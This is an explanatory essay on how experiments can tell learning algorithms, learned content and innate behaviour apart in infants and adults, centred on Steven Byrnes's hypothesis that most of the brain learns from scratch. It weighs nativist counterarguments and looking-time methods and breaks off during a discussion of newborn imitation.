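# Separating learning algorithms, learned content and innate behaviour in studies of infant and adult intelligence

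## Three sources of intelligent behaviour, and why the subject's age matters

Psychologists and neuroscientists study intelligence largely by observing behaviour, such as an adult solving a puzzle, a newborn turning towards a face, or a chick following the first moving thing it sees. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often look to such studies for hints about how to build a machine that learns as flexibly as a person. However, observing behaviour alone does not establish whether it draws on knowledge the individual acquired earlier, a response that was in place before any learning, or the process of learning itself. Someone who wants to build a general learning machine mainly needs to understand the process of learning.

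Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026) that more than 90% of the human brain contributes nothing useful at birth and becomes useful only by learning, while the rest works from birth. If he is right, what an experiment can reveal depends largely on the subject's age. Studies of newborns would mostly show hardwired responses, studies of adults would mostly show the results of decades of learning, and neither would isolate the learning process.

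### Definitions

A *learning algorithm* is the set of rules by which experience changes a system. A person who repeats a new phone number ten times remembers it longer than one who repeats it twice, and whatever in the brain turns repetition into lasting memory is part of a learning algorithm. *Learned content* is the knowledge, skills and habits that such an algorithm has stored so far, such as the phone number. *Innate behaviour* is an adaptive response that the individual did not have to learn, such as sneezing when dust gets into the nose. A response is adaptive if it helps the organism survive or reproduce.

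Each of the three has a parallel in software. To train a neural network, a programmer writes code that starts with many adjustable numbers, called weights, usually set at random, and changes them step by step as it processes examples. The training code corresponds to the learning algorithm, and the trained weights correspond to the learned content. Innate behaviour corresponds to rules that a programmer writes by hand, like the lines in a chess program that recognise checkmate. Training code can be short enough for a student to write, whereas the trained weights contain intricate structure that nobody designed. Byrnes likewise expects reverse-engineering the brain's learning algorithms to be much simpler than reverse-engineering what those algorithms have built up in an adult.

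*A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, a forum post prompted by ChatGPT, compares brains and networks differently. It starts from a confusion between the algorithm that produced ChatGPT and the algorithm that ChatGPT is. When a friend remarked that children learn language from far less data than ChatGPT needed, the post's author replied that the fair comparison is between ChatGPT's training and evolution, between its weights and DNA, and between what it picks up within one conversation and what a person learns in a lifetime. Trained weights would then correspond to what is innate.

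A commenter objected that the human brain has trillions of synapses, the connections whose strengths store what a brain has learned, while the genome has only billions of DNA letters with which to specify everything innate. The commenter concluded that something like 99.9% of what people know, in the sense of synaptic strengths, comes from their own lives. The author answered that a short program can unpack into a much longer one and that many synapses may be redundant, but later accepted most of the objection and withdrew most of the post. Evolution could still have supplied a small amount of important innate knowledge, but it is hard to believe that it supplied anything like a full set of trained weights, so learned content is the better parallel for those weights. The author also made a correction that matters for studies of adults, which is that people acquire learning skills over their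 lives. A memory trick picked up at school is a way of learning, but by the definitions above it is learned content.

The word "innate" is ambiguous here, because it applies to the learning algorithm as well as to innate behaviour. Byrnes lists what the genome could supply to a brain region that *learns from scratch*, his term for a system whose outputs help the organism no more often than chance until it has learned something. The list includes rules for changing the region's connections, rules for computing an output from what it has stored, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as the speed of learning, which may differ between regions and change with age. These give the region an *inductive bias*, meaning that it is set up to learn some patterns more easily than others, though it still has to learn them from data. Byrnes compares such a region to a blank flash drive, which is a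 complex device even though it holds no files.

Two borderline cases show how the definitions work. Byrnes imagines a bird born with a standard for what a good song sounds like but no knowledge of how to sing one, so it learns by trial and error. Most people would call the finished song innate, since every member of the species would arrive at it, but the skill of producing it is learned content. In the other case, a hardwired circuit changes with experience. A circuit in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, makes mice more aggressive the more fights they have won. Byrnes treats this as something close to a tally. One adjustable number that feeds a fixed response is much more limited than a system that can store arbitrary patterns, so he does not count it as learning from scratch.

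### The parts of the brain

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and in adults it is involved in vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. Byrnes also uses the word to include the hippocampus, which memory depends on. Beneath the cortex lies the striatum, which helps select actions based on past rewards. The cortex and striatum together make up about 80% of the volume of the human brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, makes up roughly another 10% and is best known for coordinating movement. The hypothalamus regulates hunger, body temperature and hormones. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and keeps the body breathing, and it also has visual and motor circuits. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to one that makes the mouse run.

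Byrnes uses the name Learning Subsystem for the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which he thinks learn from scratch, and Steering Subsystem for the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks do not. Neuroscientists have not settled this hypothesis, and Byrnes says he cannot tell how mainstream it is. Besides producing reflexes, the steering regions send the learning regions the reward and error signals that determine what gets learned, which is why he calls them "steering". Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay on Byrnes's theory for general readers, illustrates this with two species. Humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure, because the steering parts reward different things. The essay adds that the steering regions can still rewire somewhat throughout life, though far less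 than the cortex can.

### The argument in premises

With these terms the reasoning about age runs as follows.

1. At birth the Learning Subsystem has stored little or nothing, so any adaptive behaviour in a newborn must come from hardwired circuits in the Steering Subsystem.
2. By adulthood the Learning Subsystem has stored a great deal, and how an adult performs a task depends heavily on what it has stored.
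3. A learning algorithm is a rule for change. Different rules can lead to the same stored content, and one rule can lead to different content if the experience or the training signals differ.
4. Therefore an observation at a single age mostly reveals hardwired circuits in a newborn and stored content in an adult. The learning algorithm shows mainly in the change from one state to another, provided that the observer knows what experience came in between.

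This argument about experiments is a reconstruction from points Byrnes makes. He nearly states the first premise when he says that any adaptive behaviour at birth would have to come entirely from the parts of the brain that do not learn from scratch. The second follows from his view of the cortex as an elaborate kind of memory. For the third, he points to the transformer, the network design used in today's language models. Engineers have trained transformers to produce text, images, music or robot movements, depending on the data and training signals they supply.

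The first premise is the one most likely to fail empirically, and it would probably be false on the view of the mind that Laurence and Margolis (2015) defend in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*. They point out that both empiricists and nativists accept some innate structure, since a mind without any could not learn at all, and they cite the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that even the behaviourist is "cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". The two sides disagree about what kind of innate structure there is. Empiricists posit a few general-purpose learning systems, which come to represent numbers or other people's goals depending on the input. Nativists such as Laurence and Margolis accept general-purpose learning but also posit some innate concepts and many innate learning systems that each specialise in one domain, such as food, faces or number.

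The specialised learning systems fit the three-way division well enough, since they are learning algorithms with a narrow scope. Byrnes allows that the cortex could contain 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms and still learn from scratch, though he doubts that it contains so many. Innate concepts are harder to place, because a concept of number that a child has before any experience is not learned content but is more than a reflex. If the cortex contains such concepts at birth, premise 1 fails, because some newborn behaviour could then come from the cortex.

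Even if nativists are right, the conclusion partly holds, because a newborn who acts on an innate concept is still not displaying a learning algorithm. But the advice to engineers would change. On Byrnes's account, an engineer could reproduce the learning algorithm and leave out much of what newborns do. If later learning builds on innate concepts, as nativists hold, a machine without them might fail to learn as children do. There would also be no single learning algorithm to find, so a result about how infants learn faces need not apply to how they learn to count.

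### A toy illustration

The invented numbers below illustrate premise 3. Each imaginary learner starts with a score of 0 and on every trial moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards a target. With fraction *a* and target *T*, the score after *n* trials is *T* × (1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ). The fraction represents the learning algorithm, the target represents whatever the environment and the training signals push the learner towards, and the current score represents learned content.

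| Learner | Fraction | Target | Before trial 1 | After 5 trials | After 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

A and C run the same algorithm, and B runs a different one. An experimenter who tests only before trial 1 cannot tell the three apart, and one who tests only after 200 trials will wrongly conclude that A and B are alike and C is different. Only the scores between those two points separate A from B.

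Suppose all three also have a reflex that adds 0.5 to every score. A test before trial 1 then gives 0.5 for each of them, which measures the reflex correctly but gives no information about the fraction or the target. After 200 trials the scores are 1.5, 1.5 and 0.7. Each score combines the reflex with learned content, and a single measurement cannot separate the two.

Repeated measurements can separate the three sources. Subtracting each score from the next removes the reflex, because it contributes equally to both. On the first two trials, A gains 0.1 and then 0.09, B gains 0.3 and then 0.21, and C gains 0.02 and then 0.018. The size of the gains is still misleading, because C improves only a fifth as much as A and so looks like a slow learner. Dividing the second gain by the first gives 0.9 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.9 for C, which is one minus the fraction in each case. It therefore takes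 three measurements to show that A and C share a learning algorithm.

Real learners are noisy, and their speed of learning may change. A more basic difference is that the experimenter in the toy case knows which trial is the first, whereas someone testing a baby does not. A learner that scores 0.41 the first time anyone tests it could be learner A after five unrecorded trials, or a complete beginner with a reflex worth 0.41.

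### Why "mostly"

Infants start learning at birth, and Byrnes points out that they may start in the womb. He estimates that a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds of experience to learn from. That implies about twelve waking hours a day, which is too high because babies that age sleep more than half the time, but even half as much experience would be a lot of data. Premise 1 therefore strictly applies only to newborns, and only to abilities they could not have acquired in the womb.

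By the second half of the first year, experiments can show infants learning. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (1999), Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues played some infants made-up sentences with the pattern ABA and others sentences with the pattern ABB. They then tested all of them on sentences made entirely of new words, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Of 16 infants, 15 attended longer to the pattern they had not heard before. Each pattern was new to one group and familiar to the other, so the preference must reflect what the infants had heard during the session. The experimenters controlled the infants' experience and measured its effect, which is the kind of evidence premise 4 requires.

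The result does not show whether seven months of hearing people talk helped the infants notice such patterns. The Psychonomic Society's *Modeling the genius of babies*, an article about computer simulations of this kind of task, notes that nobody knows how strongly prior exposure to speech affects infants' performance. Most simulations do not account for this exposure, and neural-network models often start with unconstrained parameters. Alhama and Zuidema, whose guidelines the article describes, recommend building the relevant prior experience into the model's starting state.

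The problem grows with age, and researchers sometimes use "infant" broadly. In a talk from the *Developing Intelligence Mission* of the MIT-based Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), a speaker introduces core knowledge, the hypothesis that infants start life with a few systems of knowledge about things like objects and agents. The speaker says this knowledge "in some form seems to be built into our brains" and illustrates it with videos of one-and-a-half-year-olds, whom the speaker calls "already quite experienced". At Byrnes's rate, those children would have had more than 20 million waking seconds. The abilities in the videos may well rest on something innate, but the videos alone cannot distinguish built-in knowledge from knowledge that nearly every child acquires by that age.

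Adults keep their hardwired circuits. They still find food and warmth rewarding, and they still sneeze. Hardwired circuits and learned content can also combine in a single reaction. The essay in Asterisk describes a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague whose work he admires. On Byrnes's theory, the unpleasant signal comes largely from the hardwired Steering Subsystem, but the reaction also needs the concepts of a scientist and a professional acquaintance, which are learned. Adults also keep learning, so an experiment that teaches them something new can reveal a learning algorithm at work, although how quickly they learn will depend on what they already know.

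### The order of the checks

Interpreting a finding starts with deciding how far to trust the anatomical division, because the later inferences depend on it. For a finding about infants, Byrnes then asks, in order, whether the behaviour is real, whether the infant could already have learned it, and which part of the brain produces it. This order puts the easiest mistakes to catch first. There is little point in searching for the brain circuit behind a behaviour that a better experiment fails to reproduce, and a circuit in the cortex is evidence against Byrnes's hypothesis only if the behaviour was not learned.

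For a finding about adults, researchers need to check whether the task measures what the adults know or how they learn it. If neither infant nor adult studies answer the question, researchers can use controlled rearing, in which they raise an animal and control what it experiences from birth or hatching. They can then give a candidate learning algorithm the same experience and see whether it develops the same abilities.

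## Which parts of the brain learn and which are hardwired

Byrnes's division of the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem connects the question of whether a behaviour was learned to the question of which part of the brain produces it. If he is right, but not otherwise, researchers can safely infer that a useful response an animal did not learn comes from the Steering Subsystem, and that a useful response traced to the cortex was learned.

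### The hypothesis

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes divides the brain as follows.

| Part of the brain | Does it learn from scratch? | Share of brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex, including the hippocampus and part of the amygdala | Yes | About 80%, together with the striatum |
| Striatum in a broad sense, including the nucleus accumbens, the lateral septum and another part of the amygdala | Yes | Included above |
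| Cerebellum | Yes | About 10% |
| Thalamus | Not entirely | Not given |
| Hypothalamus, brainstem and some smaller structures, such as the habenula and parts of the pallidum | No | Under 10% for everything that does not learn from scratch |

The thalamus passes signals to and from the cortex, and Byrnes regards it as largely part of the machinery the cortex uses to learn. The first version of his hypothesis put 96% of the brain in the learning category, but in July 2024 he removed the thalamus and the pallidum from it and lowered the figure to "more than 90%".

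He also expects minor exceptions, such as a small cluster of cells in a learning region that produces a useful behaviour without learning it. One possible exception is the olfactory bulb, which handles smell. It develops from the same embryonic tissue as the cortex but may work more like the thalamus. One small counterexample would therefore not refute the hypothesis, but a large one or many small ones would.

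### What stays innate in a region that learns

Even in a region that learns from scratch, the genome supplies the rules, wiring plan and settings described earlier. Other parts of the brain can change some of these settings from moment to moment by releasing chemicals such as acetylcholine. The designer of an artificial network can also build in a lot without supplying any knowledge. For example, convolutional networks, which are used to recognise images, are built on the assumption that useful patterns involve neighbouring pixels and can appear anywhere in the picture. This makes learning much faster, but the network still cannot recognise a cat until it has been trained.

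Learning from scratch is also narrower than *plasticity*, which means any lasting change that a specific trigger produces in the brain. Byrnes points out that nearly all software contains values that change, such as the player's health in a video game, but nobody would call the game a learning machine for that reason. To tell the two apart, he looks at how many values can change and whether adding more would improve performance. A deep network can have millions or more, and a larger one usually performs better. The hypothalamic tally of won fights may have only one, and it is hard to see what a bigger version would be. Another circuit in the hypothalamus raises a rat's appetite for salt after repeated dangerous shortages. In the brainstem, the superior colliculus keeps its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned, even if an animal wears prism glasses that shift everything it sees.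 Byrnes guesses that this alignment might take about eight adjustable values.

Research on aggression complicates the tally example. The review *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* reports that some hypothalamic cells in inexperienced males respond similarly to males and females, but that these responses diverge after brief sexual experience. Researchers also trained animals to poke their noses into a port for the chance to attack, and the same cells became active around the poke. A counter of won fights could not produce this activity, because the experimenters invented the link between poking and fighting. Recordings from these cells alone cannot show whether the hypothalamus can store more than Byrnes allows or whether the learning happened elsewhere and reached the cells through their inputs. *Serotonin Signals Overcome Loser Mentality in Drosophila* cites evidence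 that the effect of winning in mice depends on connections between the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex, so the hypothalamus is probably not the only part of a mouse's brain that winning changes.

### Why a hardwired reaction needs its own senses

A mouse that sees a dark shape expanding overhead usually runs for shelter or freezes, because in the wild the shape may well be a bird of prey. Researchers imitate the bird with a black disc that grows on a screen. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice fled in 42 of 56 trials when the disc appeared above them, typically in under half a second. When it appeared to one side, they fled in 36 of 68 trials, typically in about 1.8 seconds.

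Byrnes argues that the visual cortex cannot supply the detector for a hardwired reaction of this kind. Some of its neurons may come to respond to expanding dark shapes, but because the visual cortex learns from scratch, which ones do so will differ between mice. The genome therefore cannot specify a connection from those neurons to the circuit for running, because the connection has no fixed starting point. The reaction needs a detector that develops in the same place in every mouse. Learning the reaction by trial and error would not work either, since the first error could be fatal. Byrnes concludes that an animal needs two visual systems, one that can learn new patterns and another, the superior colliculus, that reliably recognises a few old ones.

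Much of the evidence on the circuit fits this account. The review *The neural circuits of innate fear* notes that mice can react within 250 milliseconds, which leaves little time for processing and suggests that visual signals reach the brainstem's defence circuits directly. In *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018) found that two groups of neurons in the superior colliculus feed separate pathways for escape and freezing. According to a summary in *Genetic activation of ERK2 recapitulates core neurodevelopmental features of Rasopathy syndromes*, cells in the superior colliculus signal how threatening the disc is and excite cells in a neighbouring midbrain region, which trigger escape when their input crosses a threshold.

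However, the midbrain may not produce these reactions by itself. *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway* traced a pathway from the superior colliculus through the thalamus to the lateral amygdala, and found that damaging the amygdala blocked the full range of defensive responses to visual threats. This result is awkward for Byrnes, who places parts of the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem. He could answer that the experiment shows only that the reaction needs the amygdala, and that the detector may still be in the midbrain. He could also suggest that the amygdala had learned its role before the test, but that would need evidence.

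The cortex can also contribute to defensive reactions. The review *The Mouse Superior Colliculus* describes experiments in which a flash of light makes a mouse stop moving, and silencing certain neurons in the visual cortex significantly reduces the response. *Corticostriatal control of defense behavior in mice induced by auditory looming cues* concerns the role of a pathway from the cortex to the striatum in responses to approaching sounds. If mice show these responses without relevant learning, the findings count against the hypothesis. The bird-escape circuit is good evidence that the midbrain can recognise a threat and start a response, but weaker evidence that the learning regions play no part in hardwired reactions.

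### How the hardwired part trains the rest

Survival and reproduction come too late to serve as training signals, because an animal cannot learn from its own death. Adam Marblestone, the neuroscientist who wrote the Asterisk essay on Byrnes's theory, explains that evolution instead supplied many intermediate rewards, such as those for play and exploration. But many things people find rewarding or painful involve learned concepts, which a hardwired circuit cannot recognise.

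Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this with circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which he expects to find mainly in the striatum. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the Steering Subsystem. For example, a hardwired circuit makes a baby laugh when the circuit detects signs of mild danger, such as tickling, in an otherwise safe situation. A Thought Assessor receives input from many neurons in the learning regions and learns to predict the laugh. Inputs that don't help the prediction lose their influence. As the child's concepts become more abstract, the Thought Assessor can come to respond to jokes, although no hardwired circuit detects them.

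Marblestone says the details of this theory are far from validated, but he describes two findings that broadly fit it. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's centre for learning associations. A brain with a single all-purpose reward would not need so many. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note comes closer to a remembered song, and this error signal is suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. The reward thus depends on a comparison the brain makes. Unlike the imaginary bird described earlier, songbirds also learn the song they compare their notes with, by listening to an older bird.

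Leopold and Averbeck (2022), in *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain*, propose a similar division and describe the hypothalamus as a tutor and the telencephalon, which includes the cortex and striatum, as its student. They stress that the hypothalamus influences experience as well as reward. It motivates a young animal to explore, play and seek out others, and the telencephalon learns from these experiences. For example, a newborn that suckles gets milk and learns to recognise its mother's smell. They describe three routes through which the hypothalamus can influence the telencephalon: connections to the septum and the region around the amygdala, connections through the thalamus, and direct projections that release chemicals such as oxytocin.

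Their article is a proposal based on a review of earlier work, so it does not test Byrnes's hypothesis independently. But they agree with him that large parts of the newborn brain consist of "naive but inherently adaptable circuits". Byrnes says the closest match to his view in the literature is *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), in which George Ellis and Mark Solms draw a similar boundary between the brain's hard-wired and soft-wired domains.

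### Cortical uniformity

Byrnes argues that anyone who accepts cortical uniformity should probably also accept that the cortex learns from scratch. The adult cortex handles vision, language and planning, which seem very different. If all its areas run roughly the same algorithm, something else must explain why they do different tasks, and learning from different inputs and training signals would explain it.

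Byrnes's evidence for uniformity is partly anatomical. Most of the human cortex has six layers and some older areas have three, with fairly smooth gradations between the two types. He thinks unrelated algorithms could not blend in this way. For example, no series of useful programs leads gradually from one that sorts lists to one that solves logic puzzles. By contrast, an engineer can shrink parts of a neural network a little at a time and have a working network at every stage.

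Gary Marcus, who also led the study of rule learning in seven-month-olds, and two colleagues make the most detailed case against a single cortical algorithm in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, 2014). They say that forty years of research had produced no consensus on what that algorithm might be. They suggest that the cortex contains many different building blocks, comparable to a microprocessor's basic instructions. Their preliminary list of ten computations includes recognising images quickly, holding information in working memory and *variable binding*, which means temporarily attaching an item to a role, such as making "dog" the subject of a sentence.

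They also list physical differences between areas. One of three main types of inhibitory neuron makes up about 75% of those cells in the primary visual cortex, while a different type is the most common in the prefrontal cortex, at about 45%. Some prefrontal neurons average up to 23 times as many dendritic spines (the small bumps on which a neuron receives signals) as comparable neurons in primary visual areas. Most excitatory connections in the cortex weaken briefly when they fire repeatedly, but some in the frontal cortex strengthen. Areas that look alike under a microscope could still differ in their fine wiring if molecular labels guide which neurons connect. Marcus and colleagues observe that the well-known experiments that rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex involved only sensory areas, which might resemble each other more than they resemble the prefrontal cortex.

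Byrnes accepts that areas differ but interprets the differences as settings of one algorithm. He notes that even Jeff Hawkins, a prominent advocate of uniformity, claims only a great deal of commonality. But nobody can tell whether a 23-fold difference in spines reflects a different setting or a different algorithm without first knowing what the algorithm is. *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* (2014), which favours a single algorithm, concedes that no theory yet clearly explains the full diversity of what the cortex does. Byrnes once tried to show that one algorithm could cover all ten items on the list, but has since warned that the attempt contains mistakes. A working model that learned several of the ten using one set of rules with different settings would be much better evidence than either side has offered here.

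Marblestone's view has shifted towards Byrnes's. He co-wrote the 2014 case for diversity, proposed in 2016 that evolution had supplied many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex, and now describes the structure of the cortex as relatively simple and consistent. On this view, much of the diversity is in what trains the cortex instead of in the cortex itself. As evidence, he cites a 2023 study in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had built many special-purpose circuits there. The finding is less informative about the cortex, because a small number of cell types could still form circuits that differ between areas or contain innate knowledge.

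Evidence of diversity across brain areas does not refute Byrnes's hypothesis of learning from scratch, since his definition allows for many different learning algorithms. Uniformity does not prove it either, because areas with the same learning rules could in principle start with different contents, just as identical flash drives can hold different files. Byrnes says he cannot see how that would work, but being unable to imagine a mechanism is weaker than having evidence against it.

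### Random wiring and the size of the genome

Byrnes's other anatomical argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons found in the cerebellum, the hippocampus and many areas of the cortex. Each one combines a few incoming signals. There are 27,405 ways to choose four signals from 30, so a large population of granule cells can respond to many different combinations. Two situations that produce nearly the same signals can then activate quite different granule cells, which makes it easier for later neurons to distinguish them. Neuroscientists call this *pattern separation*.

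If chance determines which nearby signals each granule cell combines, the output of any particular cell means something different in each individual. The genome therefore cannot specify how the neurons that receive this output should respond to it, so they have to learn. Evolution could not remove this need by improving their starting connections, because no single set would suit every individual.

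Some evidence suggests that this wiring is random. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in how the equivalent cells are wired, though Byrnes is not sure that the same holds for vertebrates. He also finds it hard to believe that a genome of under 1 gigabyte specifies the connections of the 50 billion granule cells in an adult cerebellum. Even if the genome did nothing else, it could hold less than a sixth of a bit for each cell.

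A commenter on Byrnes's post accepted this argument for the cerebellum and for flies but not for the cortex. Neighbouring cells in sensory areas of the cortex tend to respond to similar things, so mixing their signals at random would not scramble them much, and evolution could still prepare the next layer to use the result. The commenter added that neurons in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles even in animals that have never seen anything. Byrnes allows that waves of spontaneous activity in the retina might train the cortex before the eyes open. His argument therefore works best for the cerebellum and is weaker for the cortex, where rival theories would put most innate knowledge.

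In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, Zador (2019) quantifies the earlier comparison between the genome and the brain's synapses. He starts with 10¹¹ neurons that have about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. Specifying the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a complete wiring diagram would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters that can carry 2 bits each, so the diagram would need roughly 600,000 times more information than the genome can hold. In contrast, the genome of a tiny worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections can hold a complete wiring diagram, and the worm's wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain.

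A small genome could still build some useful content into the newborn cortex, because a short rule can determine a great many connections. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. An innate tendency to notice faces or to treat objects as solid might need only a tiny fraction of a gigabyte.

Byrnes's confidence comes mainly from his own work rather than from these arguments. He says he has spent years trying to explain facts about psychology and neuroscience on the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch, and that the explanations have kept working. This success is some evidence for the assumption, because the assumption rules out many possible explanations. But others will find the success hard to assess until the explanations lead to predictions that could fail.

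### The case for innate knowledge

Zador uses the same limit on the genome to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that most animal behaviour is innate and that the genome stores it in compressed form, as rules for wiring the brain. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

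He adds an evolutionary argument. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while another starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If nothing else differs between them, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and they reproduce sooner. Learning is an advantage only if it eventually leads to better performance, for instance because each animal has to learn where to find fruit trees in its own area. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* develops the idea further and suggests that having to encode a brain's wiring in a small genome favours simple circuits that evolution can reuse.

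Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as one thing. Nearly all the behaviours Zador lists could come from the brainstem and hypothalamus, which would be compatible with a cortex that learns from scratch. Zador also grants that the cortex may consist of many similar circuits, perhaps with only minor variations. Only the examples from inside the cortex bear on the disagreement. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus begin to respond to particular places, so the tendency to form a map is innate even though each map is learned. Leopold and Averbeck report that the locations of face-processing areas in the primate cortex appear to be genetically determined, but that these areas function normally only after experience with faces. Both findings fit Byrnes's description of a region with an innate wiring plan and innate learning rules. They show that much of the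 cortex's organisation is innate, but not that the cortex is useful before it has learned anything.

The evolutionary argument is harder for Byrnes to answer. The commenter asked why evolution, if it could have given the visual cortex a head start by building in a sensitivity to edges, would not have done so, since edges have existed for as long as eyes have. Byrnes can reply that random wiring prevents this, but that argument is weakest for the cortex. He can also reply that the brainstem handles whatever a newborn urgently needs, but this only reduces the benefit of a head start.

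Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides hold that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, or modules, that evolved to solve particular problems. One of their arguments is that successful behaviour follows different rules in different areas of life, and an individual often cannot discover those rules in time. For example, nobody could learn from their own experience that mating with a sibling tends to produce less healthy offspring. A general-purpose learner would therefore need help. Byrnes agrees, but thinks the help comes from innate rewards and aversions in the Steering Subsystem, not from modules in the cortex. This answers the argument as far as motives are concerned, but does less to explain how a child acquires the concepts needed to understand the world.

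The core knowledge hypothesis, associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, is about such concepts. Its defenders can argue that infants must already be able to pick out objects before they can start learning about them, because the raw visual signal is not divided into objects. One alternative is that a simple innate cue starts the process. Marblestone describes a computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) that begins with a detector for events in which one moving thing sets another in motion. The model labels the likely mover as a hand, and can then learn where people are looking, on the assumption that eyes tend to turn towards hands. The model shows that a concept that appears early and reliably need not be innate, but it does not show that infants learn about hands in this way or that a similar cue could produce the concept of an object or a number.

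### If the cortex holds innate knowledge after all

If the innate knowledge researchers discovered in the cortex were only organisation, such as a location reserved for processing faces, the argument about infants and adults would still hold, because Byrnes already counts organisation as part of the learning system.

If the cortex produced useful behaviour at birth without earlier learning, experiments on newborns would still mostly reveal what is innate, but researchers would have to establish separately which part of the brain produces a response and whether the subject learned it.

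Innate knowledge that appears only as the brain matures would be harder to separate from learning, because an ability that emerges at six months when a circuit finishes growing would look much like a learned one. In the earlier toy example, comparing scores over time removed the effect of the reflex because the reflex stayed the same. If the reflex grew from 0 to 0.5 over the same trials, the scores would rise even without any learning. A change with age would then be evidence of learning only if it also depended on the infant's experience.

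The claim about adults would need a smaller correction. Most of what adults know would still be learned, because the genome is too small to hold it. But an ability shared by adults from very different cultures could be partly innate, and an experiment on adults alone would not separate the innate part from what nearly everyone learns. Innate knowledge could also help adults learn some new tasks faster than others, so how fast they learn a single task would be a poor guide to the learning algorithm.

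## Checking that an infant's ability is real and was not already learned

When researchers report that babies a few weeks old can do something clever, Byrnes recommends two checks before asking which part of the brain is responsible, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*. The first is whether the babies really have the ability, since the experiment may have been faulty or the researchers may have misread the behaviour. The second is whether the babies learned it, either since birth or in the womb.

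### How a looking-time experiment works

Babies cannot follow instructions or answer questions, so researchers infer what babies know from the few things they do readily, such as looking, sucking and, from about five months, reaching. In a *preferential looking* test, researchers show a baby two things side by side and compare how long the baby looks at each. In a *habituation* test, they repeat one event until the baby's attention falls to a preset level, then show something different. If the baby looks longer again, it has noticed the change.

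In many studies of core knowledge, babies see two new events after habituation. One event breaks a rule, for instance because a solid object seems to pass through a wall. If babies look longer at that event than at the other, the researchers conclude that the babies expected objects to be solid.

By itself, longer looking shows only that babies can tell two displays apart. They may look longer at the impossible event because it contains more movement or looks less like the event they have grown tired of. Babies sometimes prefer what is new and sometimes what is familiar, so researchers who do not commit to a prediction beforehand can count either result as a success. A parent with the baby on their lap may also influence the result by leaning towards one side, and a scorer who knows which result the team hopes for may judge unclear glances in its favour. Good studies therefore keep the people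 who handle the babies or score their looking unaware of the condition.

Small samples can also make a weak preference look strong. Suppose 16 babies each choose between two puppets. If they choose at random, a split of 12 to 4 or more will occur about 8% of the time, so at least 13 must choose the same puppet for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. Now suppose that 60% of all babies prefer that puppet. Only about one study in 15 will reach 13, and those that do will find a preference of at least 81%. If journals publish mainly these studies, readers will overestimate the preference.

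Researchers can also choose which babies to exclude and which comparisons to report. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, registered their analyses in advance and reported all of them. In one experiment, babies showed a preference on one planned analysis but not on the others. A team that had not registered its analyses could have published only the positive one.

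### Do newborns imitate?

In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues, opened their mouths or moved their fingers. Their first experiment included only six babies. Judges watched recordings of the babies without knowing which gesture each baby had seen.

The result surprised psychologists because a baby can't see its own tongue, so to copy the gesture it has to match what it sees the adult do with a movement it can only feel. Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, call this the correspondence problem. If newborns can solve it, they presumably have a built-in system that links other people's bodies to their own, and several theories of social development assume such a system. Byrnes says he became wary of research on newborns after finding the claim repeated as solid fact in two widely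 respected books, *The Scientist in the Crib* and *The Origin of Concepts*.

The main rival account, developed by the psychologist Susan Jones, is that young babies stick out their tongues at anything that interests them, perhaps as a first attempt to explore it by mouth. Flashing lights and bursts of music also make them do this. An adult's moving tongue is interesting too, so babies will seem to copy it whenever researchers compare it with something less interesting.

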